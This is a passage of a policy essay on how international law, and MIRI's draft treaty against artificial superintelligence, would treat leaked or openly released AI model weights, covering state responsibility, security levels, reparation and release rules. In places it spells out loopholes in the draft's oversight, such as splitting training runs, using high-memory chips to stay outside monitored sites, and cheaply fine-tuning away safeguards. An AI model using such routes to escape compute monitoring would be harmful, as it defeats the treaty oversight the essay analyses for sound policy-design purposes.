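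An ordinary release meets none of these tests. Meta was not a US government organ when it published Llama 2, had no public powers over the model, and as far as anyone knows was not following official instructions. International law does not usually hold the company responsible either. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article about agreements that AI agents could be built to obey, notes that private businesses have no international liability for the harm they cause. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that human rights law likewise does not oblige AI companies to take precautions against existential risk. So if anyone is answerable to other governments, it is the state, for failing to prevent the release.

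### A duty to prevent

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible anyway, because it must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. According to the Court, a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

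The Court concluded that Albania knew about the mines from evidence that it watched the strait closely and that its lookouts would have seen anyone laying them. The mines' presence in Albanian waters was not enough by itself. It would be easy to show that a government knew about an open release if the developer had announced it in advance, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. A government may not learn of a theft for months, but once it does, keeping quiet would look a lot like Albania's failure to warn. Giving a warning is also easy compared with guarding a laboratory.

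The ICJ said more about prevention in Bosnia's case against Serbia. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed over 7,000 Muslim men at Srebrenica. According to the Law Times, the Court found no evidence that Serbia had carried out the genocide or been complicit in it. But the ICJ's press release on the judgment, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), announced that Serbia had violated its obligation to prevent the genocide. Serbia had strong political, military and financial ties to the killers and had not used them to stop the massacre.

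This kind of duty is called due diligence. A state must take the measures reasonably available to it, and a court judges its effort as well as the result. The duty begins when the state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk. The state breaches it only if the feared event happens, but it cannot then excuse its inaction by showing that its efforts would have failed. For example, a government that had never inspected its leading laboratory could not defend itself by proving that the spies would have got past any inspector.

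The Srebrenica judgment is an imperfect guide to leaks, because the Court was interpreting the Genocide Convention and said it was not setting a rule for every duty of prevention. Forlati points out in *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide* that the Court also avoided spelling out what states must do and held that they are responsible only for manifest failures. A government that had passed a weak security law and enforced it half-heartedly might well meet this forgiving standard.

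Existing customary law probably does not fill the gap. *Treaty-Following AI* cites research showing that most states that have taken a position accept due diligence duties for online harm as well as physical harm. But a file of weights does no harm until somebody misuses it, unlike Albania's minefield, which endangered any ship that passed. The CCDCOE's analysis of stolen hacking tools found that a breach would be hard to show for much the same reason. A treaty would need to state the duty expressly, as Resolution 1540 did for weapons technology.

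A state cannot use its domestic law to excuse breaking a treaty. If the United States promised to prevent open releases and a court then struck down the law implementing that promise under the First Amendment, it would still be in breach. American negotiators would have to resolve that problem, or write an exception into the treaty, before signing.

### How much security is enough

RAND researchers have proposed a scale that could help specify what such a duty requires. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels (SL) according to which attackers a system could probably stop.

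| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable state hackers, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state hackers, in most of their top-priority operations |

There is little public evidence from 2026 about how secure the leading companies are. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 blog post, puts them at roughly SL3 but gives no measurements. It cites several lapses at Anthropic, including one in April, when unauthorized people reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. Using a model is less serious than stealing its weights, but the incident suggests that controls on contractors were weak.

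The company's own documents support the estimate. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company introduced a stronger security standard for its weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the list of attackers that this standard is meant to stop, which includes criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, but covers state programmes only if they use broad, non-targeted techniques. It does not cover an intelligence service that singles out Anthropic and develops a new method of attack. The blog post reports that Anthropic has since adopted some measures close to SL4, such as running only approved programs and limiting how fast data can leave its network.

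Some arithmetic shows why a limit on outgoing data helps. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights fills 8 × 10¹² bits. If the laboratory lets out only one megabit per second, a thief who uses the whole connection needs:

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days

At 100 megabits per second, the theft would take 22 hours. The slower limit gives the security team three months to notice, although it would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

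If a treaty required only "reasonable" measures, governments could dispute what that meant. A state whose laboratory was at SL3 could say that it matched the best in the industry and that nobody could expect a company to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Its accuser could reply that a government knowingly takes a risk when it lets a company build something so dangerous with only SL3 defences. The accuser has the better argument, and the Commission's separate work on cross-border harm supports it by tying the standard of care to the degree of risk. But if no laboratory can reach SL5 yet, that argument implies that the state should have forbidden the training run, which is a much larger demand than better security.

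A state's responsibility also depends on when it acted. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of requirements that would let laboratories reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The requirements are meant to stop an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The design cuts the network off from outside and keeps the weights in separate enclaves with a physical limit on outgoing data. Companies would have to plan buildings and chips years ahead, because they cannot add these defences at short notice. A government that did nothing until 2028 could truthfully say that SL5 was impossible that year, but a fair judge would also consider what it had done to prepare in 2026.

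Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. So a state could not meet a demanding duty just by ordering companies to be careful. It might have to run background checks itself and share intelligence about attackers. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a national programme to reach SL5, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings.

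None of this helps with an open release, because the company is giving the weights away. To show effort in that case, a state would need to have a law against the release and enforce it. A government that had already stopped a company at short notice, as the United States did with Anthropic in June, could hardly argue that this was unreasonable to expect.

### When the breach ends

Article 14 distinguishes a completed breach from a continuing one. The Commission's commentary gives an example that fits weights almost exactly, in which a state promises to prevent the publication of certain information and the information gets out. The breach may end on publication, because the purpose of the promise has already been defeated. The effects can last for decades without making it a continuing breach.

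The commentary contrasts this with the Trail Smelter, a Canadian metal works whose fumes drifted across the border and damaged land in Washington State. The breach in that case lasted as long as the pollution did. The drafters of an AI treaty could make a similar distinction. A state that promised to prevent a model's release would breach the treaty once, on the day of the release, while a state that promised to keep the model off public websites would be in breach for as long as a site in that country offered the file.

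The choice matters because Article 30 requires a responsible state to stop a wrongful act only if it is continuing. With the second promise, other governments could demand that the state of origin take down the files, and could check whether it had. With the first, the wrongful act might already be over, but other governments could still ask for assurances that it would not happen again, which Article 30 also provides for where circumstances require them. After a leak, those assurances might include a new security law or outside inspections of the laboratory, which would probably reassure a worried rival more than an apology would.

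### What the state owes when nobody can recall the files

A responsible state must make full reparation for the injury it has caused. It must first make restitution, which Article 35 defines as restoring the situation that existed before the wrongful act. For example, a state that seized a ship must return it. A state does not have to make restitution if doing so is materially impossible, or if the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit of restitution over compensation. Legal or political difficulty alone does not excuse it.

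Once strangers in many countries hold copies of a model, full restitution is materially impossible. The exception for impossibility applies only to the part of restitution the state cannot carry out, so it might still have to delete the copies it can reach.

Compensation under Article 36 then has to make up the difference. It covers damage that can be priced, including lost profits. A government could claim the cost of repairing hospital computers after criminals attacked them with the leaked model. Claiming for a lost military advantage would be much harder, because nobody knows what that is worth.

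The injured state would also have to connect the damage to the breach. The ICJ ordered Albania to pay Britain £843,947, the full value of the claim, even though nobody had shown that Albania laid the mines, because a warning could have saved the ships. Albania refused to pay, and the two countries did not settle until 1992. Bosnia received no compensation for Srebrenica, because the ICJ was not sufficiently certain that Serbia could have prevented the genocide. Most claims over weights would face the same problem as Bosnia's, because the injured state would need to show that better security would have stopped the theft, that the attackers used the stolen model, and that they could not have done the same damage without it. A failure to warn would be easier to link to the harm, particularly if defenders could have used the time to fix their software.

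The injured state also has to limit its own losses. If its hospitals ignored a warning, as English hospitals did before WannaCry, the state could not recover losses it might have avoided by acting on that warning.

Article 37 provides for satisfaction, which covers injuries that money cannot make good. It can be an acknowledgement, an expression of regret or a formal apology. Bosnia received satisfaction when the Court declared that Serbia had broken its obligation. After a leak, the most useful form might be a thorough inquiry with published results, since the other members would want to know how the weights got out and who had them. The United States never gave such an account of the EternalBlue leak.

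### What the injured state may do

An injured state can take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the responsible state comply. The Articles do not allow it to use force or to punish. It must normally ask the other state to comply first, keep its response proportionate to the injury, and choose measures that it can reverse as far as possible. It does not need this justification for acts that are unfriendly but lawful, such as cancelling a summit.

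These rules fit leaked weights awkwardly. Withholding payments until the other state secures its laboratories would be a fairly ordinary countermeasure. If the injured state instead suspended its own training limit and built a stronger model, it could later stop training, but it would still know how to build the model. Nor could it justify breaking into computers in countries that had done nothing wrong to delete the leaked files, because countermeasures are lawful only against the responsible state. Britain tried self-help in November 1946, when its navy swept the Corfu Channel for mines without Albania's permission, and the ICJ ruled that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty.

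Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an injured state may also respond to a material breach by suspending the treaty or, if it has only two parties, ending it. A material breach is an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a larger treaty, a state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any member may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every member's position, which is easiest to argue for arms control treaties. The United States signed the Convention in 1970 and has not ratified it, but accepts much of it as customary law. China joined in 1997.

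A material breach does not end a treaty automatically, so the injured state can choose to stay. To invoke Article 60, it must show that there was a breach. If the treaty requires only reasonable effort and the state of origin made that effort, the theft of its best model is not a breach. Rivals could then face a change in the balance of power, and Article 60 would give them no right to respond. A withdrawal clause would help. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, whether or not anyone is to blame.

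### The stricter rule for space

States chose a much stricter rule for spacecraft. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which it must authorise and continually supervise. The Liability Convention of 1972 adds that a launching state is absolutely liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. For damage in space, liability depends on fault.

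On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a huge area. The search and clean-up cost Canada about C$14 million. It claimed C$6,041,174.70 from the Soviet Union, relying on the Liability Convention among other grounds, and in April 1981 the two governments settled for C$3 million. Canada recovered about half of its claim and a little over a fifth of its costs:

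3 ÷ 6.04 ≈ 0.50 and 3 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.21

The Soviet Union did not admit liability in the settlement. The claim is still the only well-known one under the Convention, so even the stricter rule has had little testing.

An AI treaty that copied the space rules would remove the hardest questions about attribution. Nobody would need to prove that a government had secretly ordered a release, or to judge whether a laboratory's defences had been reasonable. A government could no longer avoid liability by licensing nothing and knowing as little as possible. It would have a strong reason to supervise its companies and could make them buy insurance, as some countries do with launch operators. Liability without fault might also reduce the diplomatic harm from leaks, because a state could pay for the damage without admitting bad faith.

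But satellites are much easier to trace than weights. Launches are few and conspicuous, and investigators could tell where Cosmos 954 came from. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, they might not know which model the attackers had used, or might find one that developers in several countries had altered. A falling satellite also causes damage directly, whereas leaked weights do so only when someone misuses them. If the state of origin had to pay for every such crime, it could owe enormous sums, and the amount would depend little on how careful it had been. Governments with large AI industries would probably refuse to sign a treaty with this rule, and those that did sign might hide leaks to avoid paying.

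Strict liability would also count the harm from open models but not their benefits. A country whose company published a useful model would pay when criminals misused it but receive nothing when a foreign hospital used it to defend itself. Compensation would also do little for a rival whose main complaint was losing a strategic lead. *Treaty-Following AI* raises the space regime as a possible template for AI agents that states deploy, but says that negotiating anything similar would probably be slow.

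States could copy Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty without copying the Liability Convention. A company's deliberate release would then count as an act of its state, because the state usually has time to stop it. A state would still be responsible for a theft only if it had failed to exercise due diligence. A government could try to escape responsibility by disguising a release as a theft, so the treaty would need some way to investigate how the weights got out.

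## A draft treaty, and whether release itself should be a violation

Customary law probably gives governments no duty to stop weights from spreading, so a treaty would have to create one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offer a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI, an American organisation that has warned for years that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, published the draft in November 2025. Its 15 articles limit training, chips and research in detail, but none forbids releasing a model's weights.

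### The limits

The draft treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it defines as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join, and would initially be the only members of its Executive Council. A technical body would run inspections and update the detailed rules.

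The draft treaty would require members to ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP would first have to submit the code and data and get written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval.

These limits are low. The largest LLaMA model, at about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, would have needed approval. DeepSeek's R1, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10²⁴, would have been illegal. They chose 10²⁴ partly to leave a buffer, because better methods let developers get more from the same compute every year. Part of the buffer has already gone. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a run in December 2026 needs only a quarter of what it would have needed in August 2025:

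(4 × 10²⁴) × 2^(−16/8) = 10²⁴ FLOP

So a laboratory could now train something like R1 within the limit.

The cap on post-training is meant for models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many had published the weights. Scher and colleagues concede that "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them", but they think governments can prevent large modifications, because those take a lot of chips. Under the draft, all further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training. A second developer may therefore add up to 10²³ FLOP in one run, however much the first developer used. The draft does not specify whether several smaller runs on the same model count together, so splitting up the training is the obvious way to try to get round the cap.

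### What sixteen chips can do

Members would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and run at half their top speed, which gives each one about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second:

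16 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁵ seconds, or 7.3 days

At the same speed, reaching 10²³ FLOP takes 73 days and reaching 10²⁴ takes two years. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore reach the cap on post-training in under three months. Starting a run of that size without approval would break the rules, but inspectors would have no sensors on the machine.

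Removing a model's safeguards takes much less computation. The fine-tuning run in the first section's example used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which these chips could do in about 45 minutes. The run would be legal, and nobody would have to report it, because it used less than a two-hundredth of the computation at which monitoring starts. The cap may stop people from making an old model much more capable, but it does not stop them from removing the safeguards that keep it from helping criminals.

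### Whether a release breaks the draft

Article I comes closest to a general ban. It forbids members from developing or deploying ASI, or from permitting activities that materially advance towards it. A rival could argue that publishing a strong model brings everyone who downloads it closer to ASI. But the article covers such activities only "as described in this Agreement", and the later articles describe training, chips and research.

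The transfers Article VI bans are of chips and chipmaking equipment, which members would normally refuse to export to states outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues add in their notes that members could, if necessary, also cut those states off from models offered through APIs. Cutting off API access would achieve little if a company could still post the same model for anyone to download.

Article VIII is the only article that mentions publishing. It forbids members to share banned research, including by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. Banned research could include new training methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. When DeepSeek released R1, it also published a paper explaining how it trained the model. Article VIII might forbid a paper like that, but it would not obviously cover the weights, which result from a training method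 but don't explain it. A prosecutor could argue that the weight files reveal a banned design, since anyone who has them can see how the model's layers fit together, but that argument seems weak for most models.

So releasing weights is not in itself a violation. If a company had trained a frontier-class model with 10²⁶ FLOP before the agreement and kept it closed, it could publish the weights the day after the agreement took effect without breaching any article. Its rivals would then have access to a model on a scale that no one could lawfully train again.

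A leak would not be a violation either, because the draft does not require companies to guard their weights. In an appendix on what governments could do now, Scher and colleagues recommend improving security at AI projects and working with China on standards for open weights, particularly for models that might help someone make biological weapons. They presumably left weights out of the articles because inspectors can find and count chips, while files are easy to hide.

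The draft also creates a new place for weights to leak from, because its technical body could demand a copy of any model trained under monitoring. The body would have to keep "robust security practices", but the text does not make clear who would be accountable to the members if a copy leaked.

### Companies, disputes and force

Members would have to control private companies as well as themselves. Article IV forbids them to let any entity in their jurisdiction exceed the training limits, and Article VIII requires them to prohibit and prevent banned research. The draft also covers work split between countries, such as a company in one state hiring someone in a second to operate chips in a third. A rule on weights would need a similar provision, because a company might train a model in one country and lose the weights in another.

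Article V is less strict and requires only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of small numbers of chips, which governments would find hard to track. Drafters could split the duties on weights in the same way, strictly banning open releases but requiring only reasonable efforts to prevent theft.

Under Article XI, any member could ask another to explain an ambiguous situation. The other state would have to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days. This would be useful after a leak even if nobody had broken a rule. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the Executive Council could investigate. If it found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. But the Council would act by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself or an inspection of its own laboratories.

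Article XII allows cyberattacks and military strikes as a last resort, if a member has credible evidence that someone is trying to develop or deploy ASI in violation of the agreement. Article II makes this easier to show by presuming that any unauthorised AI development beyond the limits is aimed at ASI. A state that lost or released weights would not trigger that presumption, but a group that downloaded them and trained them past 10²³ FLOP would, so the threat of force applies to the recipient. The measures also target chips and buildings, and bombing a data centre would not delete copies of the weights elsewhere.

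### When running a model is the danger

The draft's approach works only while finished models are not too dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues warn that if a laboratory trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being used, governments will have to control use as well as training, and the controls will be more invasive. They say the same of a model that can do a large part of AI research by itself, because it could find ways to train its successors with less computing power and so get around limits on hardware.

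Use is harder to check than training. Training a large model requires very fast connections between chips, so inspectors could prevent it by allowing a data centre only slow ones. The data centre could still run models, and inspectors would have to look at what a model was doing for its users to tell harmful uses from harmless ones. AI companies already screen hosted models for attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how comprehensive this screening is.

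In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to bring ASI much closer. They added that monitoring would get harder the longer governments let capabilities advance, and might become impossible. Their judgement was about AI research, but the warning applies to other dangers too. Anyone can now download GLM-5.3, which came close to Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview on a test of building cyberattacks.

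Controls on use would work worst against open-weight models. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of fast memory in total, enough to run a trillion-weight model at 8 bits per weight. The draft measures clusters by speed and ignores memory, so an owner could instead buy 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which are about as fast by this measure but have 2,256 GB. That is more than enough for a 4-bit copy of Kimi K3, which needs 1,400 GB, and the cluster could legally stay outside the monitored sites.

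Smaller models need much less hardware. In July 2026 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reported that more than thirty laptops due that autumn would be able to run models of roughly 120 billion weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which is about that size, took roughly 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, five times the draft's limit. Governments could not supervise every laptop, and few people would want them to. If models become dangerous merely to run, governments will have to stop the weights from getting out.

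### Transfer bans in older treaties

Scher and colleagues cite several older treaties that ban or restrict transfers, though as precedents for their rule on chips. In Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear powers promise not to transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly, or help other states make them. Article III lets members supply nuclear material and specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons only under international safeguards. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to transfer chemical weapons to anyone.

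Either wording could cover an open release, since a company that posts weights online gives them to anyone who downloads them. Mentioning publication explicitly would still be wise, because otherwise someone could argue that a transfer requires a known recipient.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds governments, which own all the nuclear weapons. Because companies own most AI models, the Chemical Weapons Convention is a better guide. It requires each member to ban its citizens and companies from doing anything the state may not do, and the United States passed a law to do this in 1998. A treaty on weights that followed this pattern would put a state in breach for having no law against dangerous releases, even if no company had yet released a dangerous model.

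The convention also had to deal with chemicals that have legitimate uses. It sorts them into three lists, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Members may send chemicals on the strictest list only to other members, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The recipient may not pass them on to a third state. Meta's original offer of LLaMA to approved researchers had a similar condition. But one careless recipient can spread a model much more widely than a chemical, because model weights can be copied repeatedly, while a laboratory can pass on no more nerve agent than it received.

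### Four ways to write the rule

A treaty could regulate only training, as the draft does. It could forbid the release of any model that tests above a set level of danger. It could put a state in breach only if the state failed to take reasonable care (due diligence). Or it could require a state to warn the others and limit the damage if dangerous weights got out, regardless of who was at fault.

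| Rule | A company releases a dangerous model | A thief leaks one |
|---|---|---|
| Training limit only | No breach if the training was lawful | No breach if the training was lawful |
| Release ban | Breach | No breach, unless the treaty also requires security |
| Reasonable care | Breach if the state did too little to prevent it | Breach if the state did too little to prevent it |
| Notice and mitigation | Breach if the state fails to warn others and act | Breach if the state fails to warn others and act |

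A release ban depends on good tests. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit training by a model's abilities rather than by FLOP, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before the model is trained. This problem doesn't arise at release, because testers can examine the finished model. The draft already lets its technical body test new models, though only to decide whether the limits need changing. Testers would have to assume that users will remove a released model's safeguards, since few safeguards have proved durable.

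Critics often object that only law-abiding people would respect a ban. Tech Policy Press replies that people say the same about gun laws, yet governments still ban guns and copyright infringement to good effect. It points out that anyone who wants a banned model needs somewhere to download it or a rented server to run it on, and American law can reach the companies that provide both. This argument is persuasive for casual users but less so for foreign intelligence services, the users a rival government worries about most.

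A ban would also have to survive challenges in American courts. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. American courts generally expect officials who license speech to decide quickly, apply definite standards, and allow a prompt appeal to a judge. A published test with a fixed pass mark would fit those expectations better than a rule that let officials block any model they found worrying.

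A duty of reasonable care suits theft, because even a careful state can lose a model to a skilled spy, but it suits open release poorly. If officials reviewed a model in good faith, misjudged it and let the company publish it, the state might still have taken reasonable care. Its rivals would then have no grounds for complaint, even though the weights were publicly available.

**A duty to give notice** has precedents in the draft treaty. A member that discovered an illegal training run would have to report it and halt it, and each member would need a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries in restricted research. A similar rule for weights could give a state two days to tell the other members which weights had got out, what the model could do and who probably had it. The state would then have to get the files off hosting sites in its jurisdiction and help software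 companies fix any flaws the model could exploit. A government would have less reason to hide a theft if reporting it were not an admission of fault. The first warning should probably be confidential, because criminals would learn from a public one which file to look for. On its own, this rule would let a state release any weights it liked as long as it gave notice.

Drafters could combine these approaches by banning releases above the danger level, requiring reasonable care against theft, and requiring notice in both cases. The release ban is the most controversial of these because it would take away models that many people want.

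### Research access

In an open letter in the summer of 2026, American technology companies asked the US government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* counted 77 signatories, including OpenAI and Google, which normally keep their best models closed. Anthropic and Amazon had not signed. In the copy posted by Microsoft (2026), the signatories argue that open weights allow a broad community of researchers to find flaws and develop safeguards, whereas a few closed providers become single points of failure. Signatories such as Nvidia profit when more people run models, but the argument does not depend on their motives. Qi and Wei's team, for instance, needed models it could attack to show that supposedly durable safeguards failed.

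Neither a training limit nor a duty to give notice would restrict this research. A duty of care might lead nervous governments to discourage releases that are probably harmless. A release ban would do the most damage, because it would keep outside researchers away from the most dangerous models, which most need study.

Tiered release is the usual reply. Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish most models freely. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download its weights, through an application process much like the one for genetic data from the UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights.

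Weights shared under the middle tier could leak as LLaMA's did, since Meta also vetted its applicants. Sandboxes are safer, but whoever runs one can decide which studies to allow, and a company might reject research that could embarrass it. The treaty's technical body could run them instead, but the draft does not give it the money or computers to do so.

In their letter, the companies also ask that protections respond to "real and demonstrated harms". This is sensible for spam or fraud, where governments can learn from experience and adjust. Özcan and colleagues reply that the absence of a catastrophe so far does not prove that open models are safe, and that waiting for clear evidence could be a serious mistake because nobody can recall weights once they are released.

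Chinese scholars have proposed tiers too. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented at a court round table in May 2026. Developers would only have to file paperwork for basic models. Frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment, and developers would in principle not publish core technology that bears on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of forbidden releases, including any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the last item would cover almost every good programming model.

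These proposals are not law, but they suggest that Chinese negotiators might not find a release ban strange. But a national system sorts models by what matters to that nation. Beijing might keep a valuable model at home and release another that endangers foreigners but not China. A treaty would need tiers based on a shared measure of harm.

### National independence

A country that relies on a hosted foreign model can lose access overnight, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June 2026. Cheung and Wang describe this worry in China. With a foreign closed model, data leaves the country, officials cannot inspect the system, and the owner can cut off service. A domestic closed model solves only the first two problems. A ministry or an army that holds the weights can run the model offline and fine-tune it on classified data.

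Many governments feel the same. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* says control over AI was once a niche concern and is now a widely shared priority. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), by an employee of the open-model company Reflection, compares using a closed model to renting and using an open one to owning. It says three providers handle about 88% of American companies' use of AI through APIs.

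Many national AI projects also build on open weights. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Fifty of them are building language models, and 40 of those disclose how. Nineteen build on an existing open-weight model, 17 train from scratch and 4 do both. A release ban could therefore limit the choices of the 23 projects that use open weights, but only if they wanted a model above the danger level.

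The draft's training limit would affect those that train from scratch. Even a modest national model with 7 billion weights and 2 trillion training tokens would need approval:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP

American and Chinese inspectors would both have to agree to it. If the treaty also banned strong open releases, a smaller country could neither build a leading model nor download one. That country would not get a vote on the ban, because the Executive Council can amend the draft by itself.

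One reply, which is only partly right, is that free weights do not make a country independent. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, compares them to the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies once sold in Africa. The weights cost almost nothing, but a country also needs much more expensive chips and other components, which the same supplier is willing to provide. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, presents this as an advantage and expects countries that take Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too. However, a country that quarrels with its supplier keeps a working model, though it may lose repairs and updates.

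A better reply is to offer something in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised states that gave up nuclear weapons a share in peaceful nuclear technology. The draft's preamble mentions preserving the benefits of AI, and an appendix suggests pooling resources, but no article requires the leading powers to share their models. A release ban would be easier to accept if it came with guaranteed hosted access that neither the United States nor China could switch off alone. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that some models may eventually be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them, and they think this might be the safest course.

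### Risk beyond what is already available

Defenders of openness argue that a release does little harm if people can already get something similar. An engineer at Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.3, told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of China's most advanced models changes little, because the United States has better models of its own and most people lack the computing power to use the weights on a scale that would threaten China. This may be true of threats to China from other states, but it does not address the worry about a small group that needs only one rented server for an attack.

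The argument is strongest against a country that acts alone. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on general benchmarks. These benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous. But if Washington had forbidden Anthropic to publish Opus 4, a criminal could still have used R1.

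A treaty would change this because it would bind both countries at once. If neither American nor Chinese companies may publish a model above the danger level, neither can excuse a release by pointing to the other's. That excuse would then work only if companies outside the agreement keep up or the weights are already public. Drafters could deal with public weights by fixing the comparison at the date of signature. Models that people could already download by then would stay legal, and testers would compare each new model with those rather than with more recent releases.

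The same argument can be used against leaving weights out of the draft. Once the limits stop new large training runs, the strongest closed models from before the agreement will be far more capable than anything a newcomer could lawfully train. Publishing the weights of one would greatly increase the capabilities available to others, and the training limit would not prevent it.

### Who would bear the burden

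A release ban would burden China more than the United States. The best American companies mostly sell hosted access and would hardly be affected, while open release is central to how Chinese companies compete. Cheung and Wang report that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that China has only 5% of America's computing power. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, and their Chinese counterparts spent under $40 billion. Releasing weights lets developers around the world improve Chinese models and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to run them. A Chinese negotiator could fairly describe a ban as an American attempt to take away China's way of compensating for American chip controls.

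A unilateral ban would look even worse. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that American bans on Chinese open models would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. An agreed ban on both countries' releases would carry less risk of retaliation, but only if China got something in return for signing.

The draft's training limit could be part of that bargain, since Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its technological lead under it. The United States would give up its advantage in large training runs in exchange for China giving up its freedom to publish the strongest models. Chinese companies could still sell hosted access abroad, which Beijing's proposed export controls would not restrict, according to AsiaOne. They would probably lose some customers, because American buyers do not accept a Chinese company's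 API, as a Zhipu executive said in 2025.

Beijing may also be less committed to open release than it was. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has held back one of its best models. When the commerce ministry met leading AI companies in July 2026, the options discussed included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks and thefts of AI technology as national security offences, according to Cheung and Wang. If China stops its companies from publishing their best models for its own reasons, it will give up much less by promising other states to do so.

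The other rules spread the burden differently. A duty of care is hardest on states with valuable laboratories and weak security services, whichever side they are on. A duty to give notice would make China file more reports than any other state as long as its companies released the most models. Each report would take little work, though, and Z.ai gave two weeks' warning of GLM-5.3 when no treaty required it.

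## How a rival would judge a leak under a training limit

In this section's hypothetical case, A and B are rival states whose companies build the world's strongest AI models. They have signed a treaty that forbids training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP from 1 January. Before that date, each gave the other a list of the models its companies had already trained above that limit. In November, the trillion weights of a model built by a company in A appear on a public website. The treaty has no rule about releasing or guarding weights.

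In the "old model" version of the case, the leaked model is on A's list, and the company trained it before January. The training run was lawful and the leak breaks no rule, but B still has to deal with whoever now holds the files.

In the "secret run" version, the model is not on the list and is too large and capable to have come from a lawful run. The breach happened months before the leak, and B learned of it only because the files leaked.

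### What the files reveal

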